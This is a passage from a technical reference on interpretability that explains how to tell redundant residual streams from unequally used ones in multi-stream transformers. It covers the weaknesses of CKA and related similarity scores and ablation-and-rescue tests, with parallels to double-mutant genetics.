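# How to tell redundant pathways from unequally used ones in neural networks

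## What does it mean for a network to use a pathway?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most large networks have several pathways. A pathway is any part of a network that carries information in parallel with others, such as an attention head, a residual stream or an input branch.

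When two pathways hold nearly the same activations, comparing those activations cannot show whether the second is a working spare or a copy that has no effect on anything. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to remove a pathway to save computation, and to a researcher who wants to explain how a model arrives at its output.

### Heads and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Each layer computes something from a linear projection of the vector and adds the result to the vector instead of overwriting it.

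The running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. There are hints that some heads and neurons do this.

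Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head copies information between tokens according to its own pattern. Standard code stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix, which hides how separate the heads are. Elhage and colleagues split this matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum with one term per head. An experimenter can therefore delete one head's term without changing the other heads in that layer. The heads' effects on later layers need not be additive, because those layers process the sum nonlinearly.

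### Several streams in place of one

The residual stream itself was long a single pathway. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced it with n parallel streams. Their complaint about the ordinary design was that it fixes in advance how strongly a layer's output counts against its input, and they wanted the network to learn those strengths. Hyper-connections (HC) update the streams at layer l as follows:

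x(l+1) = H_res x(l) + H_post^T F(H_pre x(l))

Here x(l) is a table with n rows, one per stream, and F is the layer's own computation, either attention or feed-forward. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the three sets of weights convenient names.

- H_pre is the read map. It holds n weights and forms a weighted sum of the streams, so that F receives one vector of ordinary width.
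- H_post is the write map. It also holds n weights, and it adds the output of F to each stream in that stream's own proportion.
- H_res is the residual mixer, an n-by-n table that recombines the streams along the skip path, the route that bypasses F.

With one stream and every weight equal to 1, the equation reduces to the ordinary x + F(x). Each map has a part that stays constant after training. In the versions now in use, each map also has a part that the network computes from the current streams, so the weights can differ from token to token.

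Zhu and colleagues initialize the streams as n copies of the input vector and sum them after the last layer to compute the output. They choose the initial weights so that the untrained network behaves like an ordinary transformer. The mixer leaves each stream unchanged, every write weight is 1, and each layer takes its input from one stream, in rotation. All streams therefore receive the same additions and remain exact copies at every depth. So even before training, a hyper-connected network has identical pathways, and each layer uses only one of them as input.

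Training makes the copies differ. In a large trained model with four streams, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 1.0 between the streams at the first attention layer, meaning they point in the same direction, and lower values soon after. The extra streams also help. When Zhu and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model, learned weights on a single stream did slightly worse than the ordinary design, while four streams lowered the validation loss from 2.811 to 2.781. The lower loss does not show which of the four streams the trained network depends on.

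Unrestricted mixers can amplify signals too much because they multiply across layers. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that in a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of the mixers could magnify a signal nearly 3000-fold in the worst case, and training became unstable. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only mixers that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to one. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones and cannot be larger than the largest of them. Mixing also leaves the sum of the streams unchanged, because the columns sum to one. The product of two such mixers meets the same constraints, so both properties hold over any number of layers.

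The network computes the mixer by exponentiating a table of raw weights and then rescaling its columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, and the worst-case gain was about 1.6. The row rule also means that only unequal write weights, not mixing, can separate streams that are still identical, because the average of equal vectors is the same vector.

Released models now use these designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models built on mHC, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that other frontier models have also adopted such architectures, but questions how much the constrained mixer contributes. In the paper's 15-billion-parameter test model, the loss was 1.659 with the mixer and 1.660 with no mixing.

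When the streams are not mixed, each one is the original vector plus every earlier layer's output, weighted by that layer's write map. All the streams therefore combine the same vectors in different proportions, so we should expect some resemblance between them from the construction alone, whatever the later layers do with them.

### Present, usable and used

Saying that a network "uses" a pathway can mean several things that are easy to confuse. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representations, and its distinctions also apply well to pathways.

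The weakest claim is that a pathway contains information about a variable, meaning that its activations depend statistically on the variable. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the variable. It doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even though an interceptor without the key learns nothing from them.

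A stronger claim is that the information is in a usable form. The same theory makes this precise by fixing a family of predictors, such as all linear ones, and counting only the reduction in uncertainty that a member of the family can achieve. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a pathway encoding a variable in a highly nonlinear way may therefore hold a lot of information in total but little that is usable. In the standard biological example, the retina's signals contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until later stages of the visual system have reformatted the signals. This processing can greatly increase the usable information, though it never adds to the total.

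Whether information is usable depends on the family of decoders the researcher picked. Linear decoders are a reasonable choice for a transformer because each layer begins with a linear projection of the residual stream. But this choice assumes something about what the next layer can compute, and it doesn't show whether the layer actually uses the information.

The remaining claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that if the activations in the pathway were different, something downstream would change. Baker and colleagues describe a subject who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way they drift overall. Many nerve cells may carry relevant information, in an accessible format, about the directions of single dots or small clusters, but perhaps only some of those cells contribute to the judgement. Interventions on a particular brain area altered monkeys' decisions,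 which is evidence that the area contributes.

An experimenter can find that a network depends on a pathway without knowing what the pathway carries, so use should not be treated as usability with something added. Similarly, researchers have identified the neural states behind prey detection in frogs without being able to establish the format or exact content of those states.

To support a claim that a network uses a pathway, we need to measure how much interfering with the pathway changes the output. For language models, the measure is usually the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For each possible next token, we take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability in the intact model and its probability in the disturbed one, then average these logarithms, weighted by the intact probabilities. The result is zero if the distributions are identical, and it has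 no upper limit. If the intact model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the disturbed model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them in this example gives about 0.37.

*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) studies the streams of an mHC model with 781 million parameters. It uses KL divergence, with the intact model's distribution first, averaged over the tokens of the text. KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions change, whether or not they get worse. This was useful in one experiment because the model passed a check of factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, so counting correct answers would have revealed little.

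Given a measure of damage, we can define the ways a network uses two pathways together by what happens when one or both are missing. The pathways are functionally redundant if either alone is enough for the task, so that losing one does little damage and losing both does a lot. Use is asymmetric if the network depends on one much more than on the other, whatever the two contain. Use is complementary if each supplies something the other cannot replace, so that losing either one does a lot of damage. Real pairs may fall anywhere between these cases.

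### Three networks with identical streams

Suppose a variable x has mean 0 and variance 1, two streams both hold x exactly, and the target output is x. Network A reads only stream 1. Network B averages the two streams. Network C reads stream 1, but uses stream 2 if stream 1 is missing. Whenever both streams are present, all three networks output x.

We remove a stream by setting it to zero and measure the damage by the mean squared error, in place of the KL divergence used for a language model.

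| Network | Stream 1 removed | Stream 2 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads stream 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: averages both streams | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C: reads stream 1, falls back on stream 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without stream 1, network A outputs zero and misses by x, so its mean squared error is 1, the mean of x squared. Network B outputs x/2 when either stream is removed, so it misses by x/2 and its mean squared error is 1/4. Network C switches to the other stream when one is removed, so its error doesn't increase until both are removed.

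Network A shows asymmetric use and network C shows redundancy. Network B shows neither, because it depends on both streams equally and neither compensates for the loss of the other. When one is removed, the remaining stream contributes the same half as before. The joint error of 1 is larger than the sum of the two single errors only because the errors are squared, so it is not a sign of backup. Each removal shifts the output by x/2, and the two shifts add up to exactly x. Identical streams can also be used in a complementary way. For example, a network that outputs the value of stream 1 only when stream 2 holds the same value, and zero otherwise, would have an error of 1 in all three columns.

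Comparing the streams cannot distinguish these networks. Cosine similarity is 1 for all of them, and so is CKA, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. A decoder would recover x perfectly from either stream. Any other score computed only from the two streams would also be the same for every network, because the streams are identical in every case.

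The read weights are more informative because they distinguish B, which weights the streams equally, from A, which puts all its weight on stream 1. But on ordinary inputs they don't distinguish A from C, which also puts all its weight on stream 1. A and C differ only in what happens when that stream is missing. In mHC, a network could plausibly shift its read weights when a stream is missing, because it computes them partly from the streams themselves.

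Network C also shows that removing pathways one at a time can mislead. Removing either stream alone does no damage, so someone might conclude that the network needs neither, even though every output of the intact network comes through stream 1. The network's dependence on the streams shows up only when both are removed together.

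## What do similarity scores measure, and why can they mislead?

The streams in the three small networks above were exact copies. Two pathways in a trained model are usually similar but not identical, so researchers score their similarity. The most common measure is linear CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks.

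### How CKA is computed

We run the network on n inputs and record one pathway's activations in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each feature (each number in the activation vector). We record the other pathway's activations on the same inputs in a table Y. The tables must have the same number of rows but can have different numbers of columns. We then centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean, so that every feature averages zero.

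CKA compares how the two pathways arrange the inputs. The table XX^T holds the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which is large and positive when the pathway responds to two inputs in a similar way. YY^T holds the same for the other pathway. If both pathways treat the same inputs as similar, the two tables have large entries in the same places. To measure this, multiply the tables entry by entry and add up the products:

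sum over i, j of (XX^T)_ij (YY^T)_ij = tr(XX^T YY^T) = ||Y^T X||_F^2

Here tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and the Frobenius norm ||·||_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Apart from a factor that depends on n, each entry of Y^T X is the covariance of one feature of Y with one feature of X. The sum over pairs of inputs is therefore also a sum of squared covariances over pairs of features.

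This sum grows with the size of the activations, so the last step divides it by the norms of the two tables. XX^T and X^T X have the same norm, which gives

CKA = ||Y^T X||_F^2 / (||X^T X||_F ||Y^T Y||_F)

If we write each table of pairwise similarities as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is at most 1 because it is a cosine, and at least 0 because its numerator is a sum of squares.

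A score of 1 means that the two tables of similarities are proportional. A score of 0 means that no feature of one pathway correlates with any feature of the other, though the pathways may still be related nonlinearly. For example, if s is distributed symmetrically around zero, a pathway holding s and a pathway holding s squared have a CKA of 0, even though s determines s squared. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a nonlinear measure of similarity, usually the RBF kernel, which decays with the distance between two inputs. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and RBF versions in most experiments, and later work has mostly used the linear one.

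### Which transformations leave CKA unchanged

Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA. A rotation replaces X with XU, where UU^T is the identity, so XX^T stays the same. Multiplying all the activations by the same constant doesn't change CKA either, because the constant cancels.

Other invertible linear maps generally change CKA. In their study of ablation and rescue, Peng and colleagues mistakenly describe CKA as invariant to invertible linear transformations, citing Kornblith and colleagues. But Kornblith and colleagues list linear CKA as lacking that invariance, and they argue that a useful score should lack it.

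For example, suppose a pathway holds the pair (10s, t), where s and t are uncorrelated variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing the first feature by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 gives (s, 10t). This map can be undone exactly, so the two versions hold the same information, and a linear decoder can extract it from either. Yet their CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. The misstatement doesn't affect Peng and colleagues' scores or intervention results, but a reader who relied on it would take a low CKA as proof that no linear map connects two streams.

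Kornblith and colleagues had two reasons for wanting a score that depends on scale. They proved that a score invariant to every invertible linear map gives the same result for any two full-rank representations with at least as many features as inputs, so it cannot distinguish wide layers on a small dataset. They also observed that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and a score that ignores scale discards this similarity.

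Invariance to rotation makes sense when the pathways belong to different networks, because separately trained networks have no common coordinate system. It is less suitable for the streams of a hyper-connected model, since the read map adds them feature by feature before each layer. Suppose one stream holds (s, t) and another holds (t, −s), the same pair rotated by 90 degrees. Their CKA is 1, but a layer that reads the first feature gets s from one stream and t from the other, so one stream could not replace the other without new weights in that layer.

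### Cosine, CCA and Procrustes

Cosine similarity does detect this rotation. It compares the two activation vectors on each input, and for (s, t) and (t, −s) it is always 0. It requires both pathways to have the same width and coordinates, as residual streams do. The original work on hyper-connections compared streams by cosine similarity. Peng and colleagues preferred CKA as more robust, but the two scores measure different things, and there is a good case for reporting both for streams that feed the same layer.

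Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted combination of X's features and a weighted combination of Y's features that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations stays the same under rescaling or any other invertible linear map of either set of features. Two common variants give less weight to minor directions. SVCCA drops low-variance directions before the analysis, and PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the activations its direction accounts for.

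Kornblith and colleagues showed how closely CCA and CKA are related. Split each table into its principal components, the uncorrelated directions that account for the most variance, in descending order. Let u_i be the pattern that component i of X traces over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let λ_i be proportional to its variance. Let v_j and μ_j be the same quantities for Y. The averaged squared CCA correlation for two pathways with p features each is

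sum over i, j of (u_i · v_j)^2 / p

and linear CKA is

sum over i, j of λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)^2 / (sqrt(sum of λ_i^2) sqrt(sum of μ_j^2))

CKA thus counts the same overlaps as CCA but weights each by the variances of the two components involved.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences that remain after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. If we first centre both sets and scale each to a norm of 1, the distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2.

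### When the answer sits in a small direction

Because of the variances in its formula, CKA can be misleading when a network depends on a direction with little variance. Let s, t and u be uncorrelated variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the correct output is t.

Suppose two streams hold (10s, t) and (10s, u), and only the first contains the answer. The only nonzero covariance between the streams is between their copies of 10s. It equals 100, so the numerator of CKA is 100 squared, or 10,000. Within each stream, the features have variances of 100 and 1, so each of the two norms in the denominator is the square root of 10,001. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

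Now suppose two streams hold (10s, t) and (10u, t). Both contain the answer, t, in the same place and at the same scale. The only nonzero covariance between them is that of t with itself, which is 1, and CKA is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

The other scores do no better at picking out the pair of streams that both carry t:

| Score | (10s, t) and (10s, u) | (10s, t) and (10u, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
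| Cosine similarity of the whole tables | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Average CCA correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.02 | 1.98 |

CCA gives both pairs the same score because each pair shares one of two variables, and the score doesn't depend on which variable the task needs. The other three scores depend mainly on whether the pair shares the variable with the large variance.

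The next layer can easily extract the small direction because it computes weighted sums of the features. A weight of 0 on the large feature and 1 on the small one gives exactly t. A feature's share of a pathway's variance depends on its scale, but a large weight can make up for a small scale. A feature's variance is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output.

CKA can also be high when the imbalance is smaller than a factor of 10. For streams (as, t) and (as, u), CKA is a^4/(a^4 + 1), with fourth powers because the formula multiplies variances, which are already squares. With a = 3, t and u have nothing in common and each makes up a tenth of its stream's variance, but CKA is still 0.988. In a multi-stream model, a large shared component can likewise keep the score high, while a difference that the next layer depends on barely changes it.

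### Tests against behaviour

Similarity scores show the same weakness on real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took activations from BERT, an early transformer language model, and deleted their principal components one at a time, smallest first. To measure the lost information, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to classify sentences as positive or negative from the remaining activations. They counted a score as detecting the change once it placed the damaged activations further from the originals than those of a BERT model trained from a different random start.

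In the last layer, CKA passed that threshold only after 97% of the components were removed, when the probe's accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance passed it at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when it was 75%. But PWCCA failed a different test: it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random starts than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

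Ding and colleagues then used rank correlation to measure how well each score's ranking of differences between representations matched the ranking of differences in function. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

| What varied between the representations | What measured function | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer depth | Probe for sentence sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
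| Random start and deleted components | Probe for sentence sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random start of the last training stage | Accuracy on sentences where a word-overlap shortcut fails | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random start of both training stages | Accuracy on a stress test with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

All three scores correlate well with function when the representations come from different depths of the network, but none correlates well on the last and subtlest comparison. The probes also measure only whether information is usable, and BERT may not use it.

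Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for changes that lower CKA without affecting the task. They copied a set of activations and shifted some of the rows of the copy by a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ||m||^2 / E||x||^2 × sqrt(D)

where ρ is the share of rows left in place (at most half), m is the mean of those rows, E||x||^2 is the average squared length of all rows, and D estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. The direction of the shift doesn't appear in the formula. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, the layer's output doesn't change at all, however low CKA falls.

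The formula also covers a single outlier. Moving one row far away has the same effect on CKA as moving all the others, so ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001. Such outliers occur in practice. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced a block of high similarity between the later layers of large image classifiers to a few dominant inputs.

Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect in an image classifier. They took its activations just before the output for 10,000 training images, fitted linear boundaries between the classes, and shifted some of the activations without crossing a boundary. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell towards 0, but the same boundaries classified more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the shift.

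They also retrained the classifier to match its old outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% when they pushed the similarity between all layers as high as possible, and 85.4% when they pushed it as low as possible. They could also make the map of similarities between layers look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a network with raised similarities, they found that training had displaced a group of images from a single class, much as in their theorem.

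These networks show that CKA places few limits on what a network does. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such a mismatch, since the second training run was designed to produce it. Davari and colleagues say that some of the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications, and that they did not intend to discredit CKA. They advised using several measures together.

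Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested this advice with 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets. They trained groups of networks that should differ in known ways and checked whether each measure could separate the groups. No measure did well in every setting. Averaged over six tests, CKA ranked first among the measures for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for models of graphs.

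One of the six tests comes close to measuring which features a network uses. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the training data that gave away the correct label for some groups of networks and were random for others, so that the networks would rely on the clues to different degrees. They then measured how well each similarity score separated the groups, with 1 being perfect. In the example results, CKA scored 1.00 for a vision model and a graph model. For BERT it scored only 0.38, while the best measures reached 0.64. CKA ranked first overall for this kind of network, but it was poor at detecting which features the models relied on.

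All these benchmarks compare representations from different networks or layers. None compares two parallel pathways that feed the same layer, where the network could use only one of them.

### Too few inputs

CKA can be high just because the sample is small. If X and Y are independent random noise, each with n inputs and p features, their CKA is about p/(n + p) instead of 0. With 1,000 features, that is 0.09 for 10,000 inputs and 0.91 for 100. This happens because the diagonal of a similarity table holds each input's dot product with itself. When there are many features, these entries are much larger than the rest, so any two tables of noise look alike.

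*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about this bias. The estimator in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) sets the diagonal entries to zero before it compares the tables. It also processes the data in small batches, because the obvious way of computing CKA keeps activations for the whole dataset in memory.

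The number of inputs needed for a stable score depends on the version of the score. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable at 10,000 images, while an RBF version that counts only close neighbours needed 30,000.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*POUR* (2025), a paper on removing learned information from networks, proves that stretching some features slightly more than others changes CKA only slightly. This is consistent with the earlier example, where CKA dropped to 0.02 when the relative scale of the two features changed by a factor of 100.

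Irrelevant noise, on the other hand, can lower the similarity score of two pathways that share a representation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a representation that occupies k dimensions with a copy that has strong noise added across many dimensions. With P data points, their CKA is at most about the square root of k/P. For 10 dimensions and 10,000 data points, the limit is about 0.03. As with the smaller pair (10s, t) and (10u, t), a layer that reads only the shared part would receive the same input from both pathways.

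Scores can also give conflicting results without any noise. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares CKA with neighbour overlap, which counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in two representations. If we distort all distances but keep their order, every input keeps its nearest neighbours, so the overlap stays perfect, but CKA can change. Two models that rank all distances identically can therefore pass a test based on neighbours and fail one based on CKA.

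In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) study pairs of networks that solve a hard task with no more units than it requires. They prove that if an invertible linear map connects the two networks' activations at two successive layers, then the individual units at the earlier layer must also match, apart from their order and scale. Such networks meet a strict standard of similarity whenever they meet a lenient one, so it matters little which standard a score is based on.

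The theorem covers only units that the task and the next layer use. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of used units a network needs to solve it, and the guarantee weakens as the layer's width grows beyond that number. A network with a spare pathway, or with one that later layers never use, has more units than the task requires. So the theorem helps least when we want to tell redundancy from unequal use.

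### What similarity scores are good for

Similarity scores take little compute because one set of activations, recorded during ordinary runs, is enough to compare every pair of pathways at every layer. Testing by intervention requires new runs for each pair. An intervention also puts the network into a state that may never have occurred in training, whereas a similarity score describes the network as it normally runs.

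CKA is also good at matching layers between networks, the task Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for. They trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starts, then tried to find each layer's counterpart in another copy by picking the most similar layer. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA and at most 10.6% for plain CCA. On transformers the gap disappeared, and all the scores did reasonably well.

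CKA can also point to wasted computation. In a classifier made eight times deeper than the original, CKA was high between the last layer and more than half of the others, which suggested that the later layers added little. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The accuracy of these classifiers stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

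For parallel pathways, a similarity score can show whether streams that began as copies have diverged, at which layers, and which streams form groups with similar high-variance content. If two streams have the same length and a cosine similarity of 1 on every input, they are still exact copies. A high score short of that makes a pair worth testing for redundancy, but low-scoring pairs are worth testing too. For example, (10s, t) and (10u, t) have a CKA of only 0.0001 but could be fully redundant for the task.

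## How do ablation and rescue separate redundancy from unequal use?

Removing streams can distinguish network A, which uses only stream 1, from network B, which averages both streams, and from network C, which uses stream 2 only when stream 1 is missing. Peng and colleagues designed a test of this kind for models with several residual streams. They remove two streams at once, restore one, and measure how much of the damage disappears.

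### The procedure

For a pair of streams i and j at one layer, the steps are:

1. Run the intact model on a text. Store its next-token probabilities, the activations of every stream, and the weights with which the hyper-connections mix the streams.
2. Run the model again with those mixing weights frozen. At the chosen layer, set streams i and j to zero for every token and leave the other streams at their stored values.
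3. Compute the KL divergence between the intact and the new probabilities, averaged over tokens. This is the joint damage, KL(−i,−j).
4. Put back the stored activations of stream i, keep stream j at zero, and compute the divergence again. This is KL(+i,−j).

The recovery score is the share of the joint damage that the restored stream undoes:

Recovery(+i,−j) = 1 − KL(+i,−j) / KL(−i,−j)

If the joint damage is 2.0 and restoring stream i lowers it to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. Peng and colleagues repeat this for every pair of streams. They interpret high scores in both directions as redundancy, lopsided scores as asymmetric use, and low scores in both directions as a sign of complementary use.

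The experiment zeroes the two streams at one layer only. Later layers add their own outputs to these streams, and the residual mixer mixes in content from the other streams. The experiment therefore removes only what the two streams had accumulated up to that layer.

Freezing the mixing weights also affects what the test can detect, because it stops an mHC model from rerouting around a missing stream. If network C switches to its spare by shifting its read weights, freezing them prevents this, and C gets the same scores as A. Running the experiment with and without freezing would show how much of a model's backup depends on rerouting.

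### Restoring one stream is the same as removing the other

Step 4 restores stream i's activations from the intact run. At that layer, the model then differs from the intact run only in that stream j is zero. Ablating j alone produces the same state, so a rescue run gives the same result as a single ablation.

Three measurements therefore determine both scores. Let a be the damage without stream i, b the damage without stream j, and c the damage without both. Then

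R_i = Recovery(+i,−j) = 1 − b/c

R_j = Recovery(+j,−i) = 1 − a/c

The score for restoring i depends on how much the model's performance drops when j is lost. This saves computation. With four streams, each layer has six pairs and twelve rescue runs, but the rescue runs contain only four different states, so ten ablation runs give the same information as eighteen.

The equivalence also matters for comparing scores. Suppose stream 3 stays ablated, and restoring stream 0 scores higher than restoring stream 2. Both restorations leave the model in the same state, with only stream 3 ablated, so the scores differ only because ablating streams 0 and 3 together did more damage than ablating streams 2 and 3 together.

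Subtracting the two scores gives a measure of asymmetry:

R_i − R_j = (a − b)/c

This is positive when the model depends more on stream i. Adding them gives

R_i + R_j = 2 − (a + b)/c

which exceeds 1 exactly when the joint damage c is larger than a + b. The difference and the sum can vary separately, so a pair of streams can be redundant and unequally used at the same time.

The scores mean little when the joint damage, c, is close to zero, because c is in the denominator. For example, if a model has three interchangeable copies of a stream and needs only one, removing any two does no damage, and the recovery score is 0/0. *Dual Attention Residuals* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the score to models with two streams and prevents division by zero with a denominator floor of 10^−12. The floor doesn't make a tiny c more informative, so c is worth reporting alongside the scores.

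### What the method takes from genetics

Peng and colleagues borrowed the design from experiments on genes. A biologist silences a gene, observes a defect, and then restores the gene's function. If the defect disappears, this is strong evidence that losing the gene caused it.

Biologists need the second step because their tools are imprecise. RNA interference silences a gene by destroying the messenger RNA that cells copy from it, but the silencing molecules can also affect other genes. In *Specificity of RNAi, LNA and CRISPRi as loss-of-function methods in transcriptional analysis*, Stojic, Lun and colleagues (2018) treated human cells with two control molecules that should have silenced nothing. One changed the activity of 8 genes, and the other changed the activity of 53.

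Peng and colleagues cite a commentary on this problem, *Minimizing the risk of reporting false positives in large-scale RNAi screens*, in which Echeverri, Beachy and colleagues (2006) call rescue the most convincing control. The cell receives a working version of the gene that resists the silencing molecule. If the defect remains, the molecule probably caused it by affecting something other than that gene. They also recommend "redundancy", by which they mean silencing the same gene with several different molecules, not having two genes that do the same work.

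In a cell, rescue helps rule out the possibility that the intervention hit the wrong target. A network doesn't need this check, because setting a stream to zero changes exactly that stream. Restoring both streams would reproduce the intact output by construction, which tests the code but not the model.

Double mutants are a closer parallel. Geneticists compare organisms that lack one gene, the other, or both, which corresponds to measuring a, b and c. *Genetic interaction networks* explains that two genes interact negatively if the double mutant has a stronger defect than the single mutants predict for genes that work independently. In the extreme case, synthetic lethality, each single mutant survives but the double mutant dies. *Paralogous Genes Involved in Embryonic Development* gives a milder example that behaves like Network C: the genes Meis1 and Meis2 can compensate for each other,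 and only the loss of both stops the lens of the eye from developing.

Two genes can also be both redundant and unequal. In thale cress, losing the gene ANT makes the flowers abnormal, while losing the related gene AIL6 has no visible effect. Losing both is worse than losing ANT alone. *AINTEGUMENTA-LIKE genes have partly overlapping functions with AINTEGUMENTA* calls this unequal genetic redundancy.

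A further difference is that organisms can adapt to a missing gene. In zebrafish, lowering the activity of the gene egfl7 with antisense molecules causes severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a mutated egfl7 have no obvious defects, at least partly because other genes become more active (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017, *Genetic compensation*). A trained network keeps the same weights from one run to the next, so its later layers can compensate for a missing stream only within the run, through computations those weights already define.

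### How much joint damage should we expect?

To say that the joint damage is larger than expected, we need a rule for predicting it, which geneticists call a neutrality function. If two mutations each cut a yeast colony's growth to 70% of normal, a product rule predicts 49% for the double mutant. An additive rule, which adds the losses, predicts 40%, and a minimum rule, which takes the worse of the two single mutants, predicts 70%. A double mutant growing at 49% would show no interaction under the product rule but would show one under the other two.

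*The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) compares these rules on a dataset of over 20 million yeast strains. For pairs in which the healthier single mutant had 72% of normal growth, the median error was 0.8% under the product rule, 9.8% under the additive rule and 16.8% under the minimum rule. The paper argues that a good rule should classify most pairs as non-interacting, because two genes picked at random are unlikely to interact.

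Researchers often compare the joint damage with a + b. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls joint damage above the sum the signature of redundancy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it must name a later year than the one in the prompt. The paper measured the difference between two sets of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Ablating one feed-forward layer lowered this difference by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate drops (0.891).

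For a difference of logits, the sum of the drops from the individual ablations is a sensible benchmark, because if the ablations' shifts to the logits add, the drops in the difference add too. KL divergence doesn't add in this way.

"Redundancy" can also refer to the opposite pattern, in which ablating components together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the word this way and reports the pattern in 94.1% of the cases in its three-way ablations. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes one way the pattern can arise without any backup. If one component feeds another, ablating the first already removes part of the second's input, so ablating the second as well adds less damage.

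### The additive benchmark

Peng and colleagues don't say what scores to expect from two streams whose effects add. The benchmark derived below is original to this reference. It assumes that removing both streams shifts the logits by the sum of the shifts from removing each one alone, and that all these shifts are small.

For a small shift Δz, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the approximation

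KL ≈ ½ Δz^T F Δz, with F = diag(p) − pp^T

where p holds the intact model's probabilities. There is no term proportional to the shift itself because, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the result more simply: the divergence is half the variance of the logit shift, with each token weighted by its intact probability. Doubling a shift therefore quadruples the damage.

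Let u be the shift from removing stream i and v the shift from removing stream j. If the shifts add, then a is half the variance of u, b is half the variance of v, and c is half the variance of u + v. This gives

c = a + b + 2ρ sqrt(ab)

where ρ is the correlation between u and v under the same weighting. It works like the cosine of an angle: ρ is 1 if both removals push the prediction in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles.

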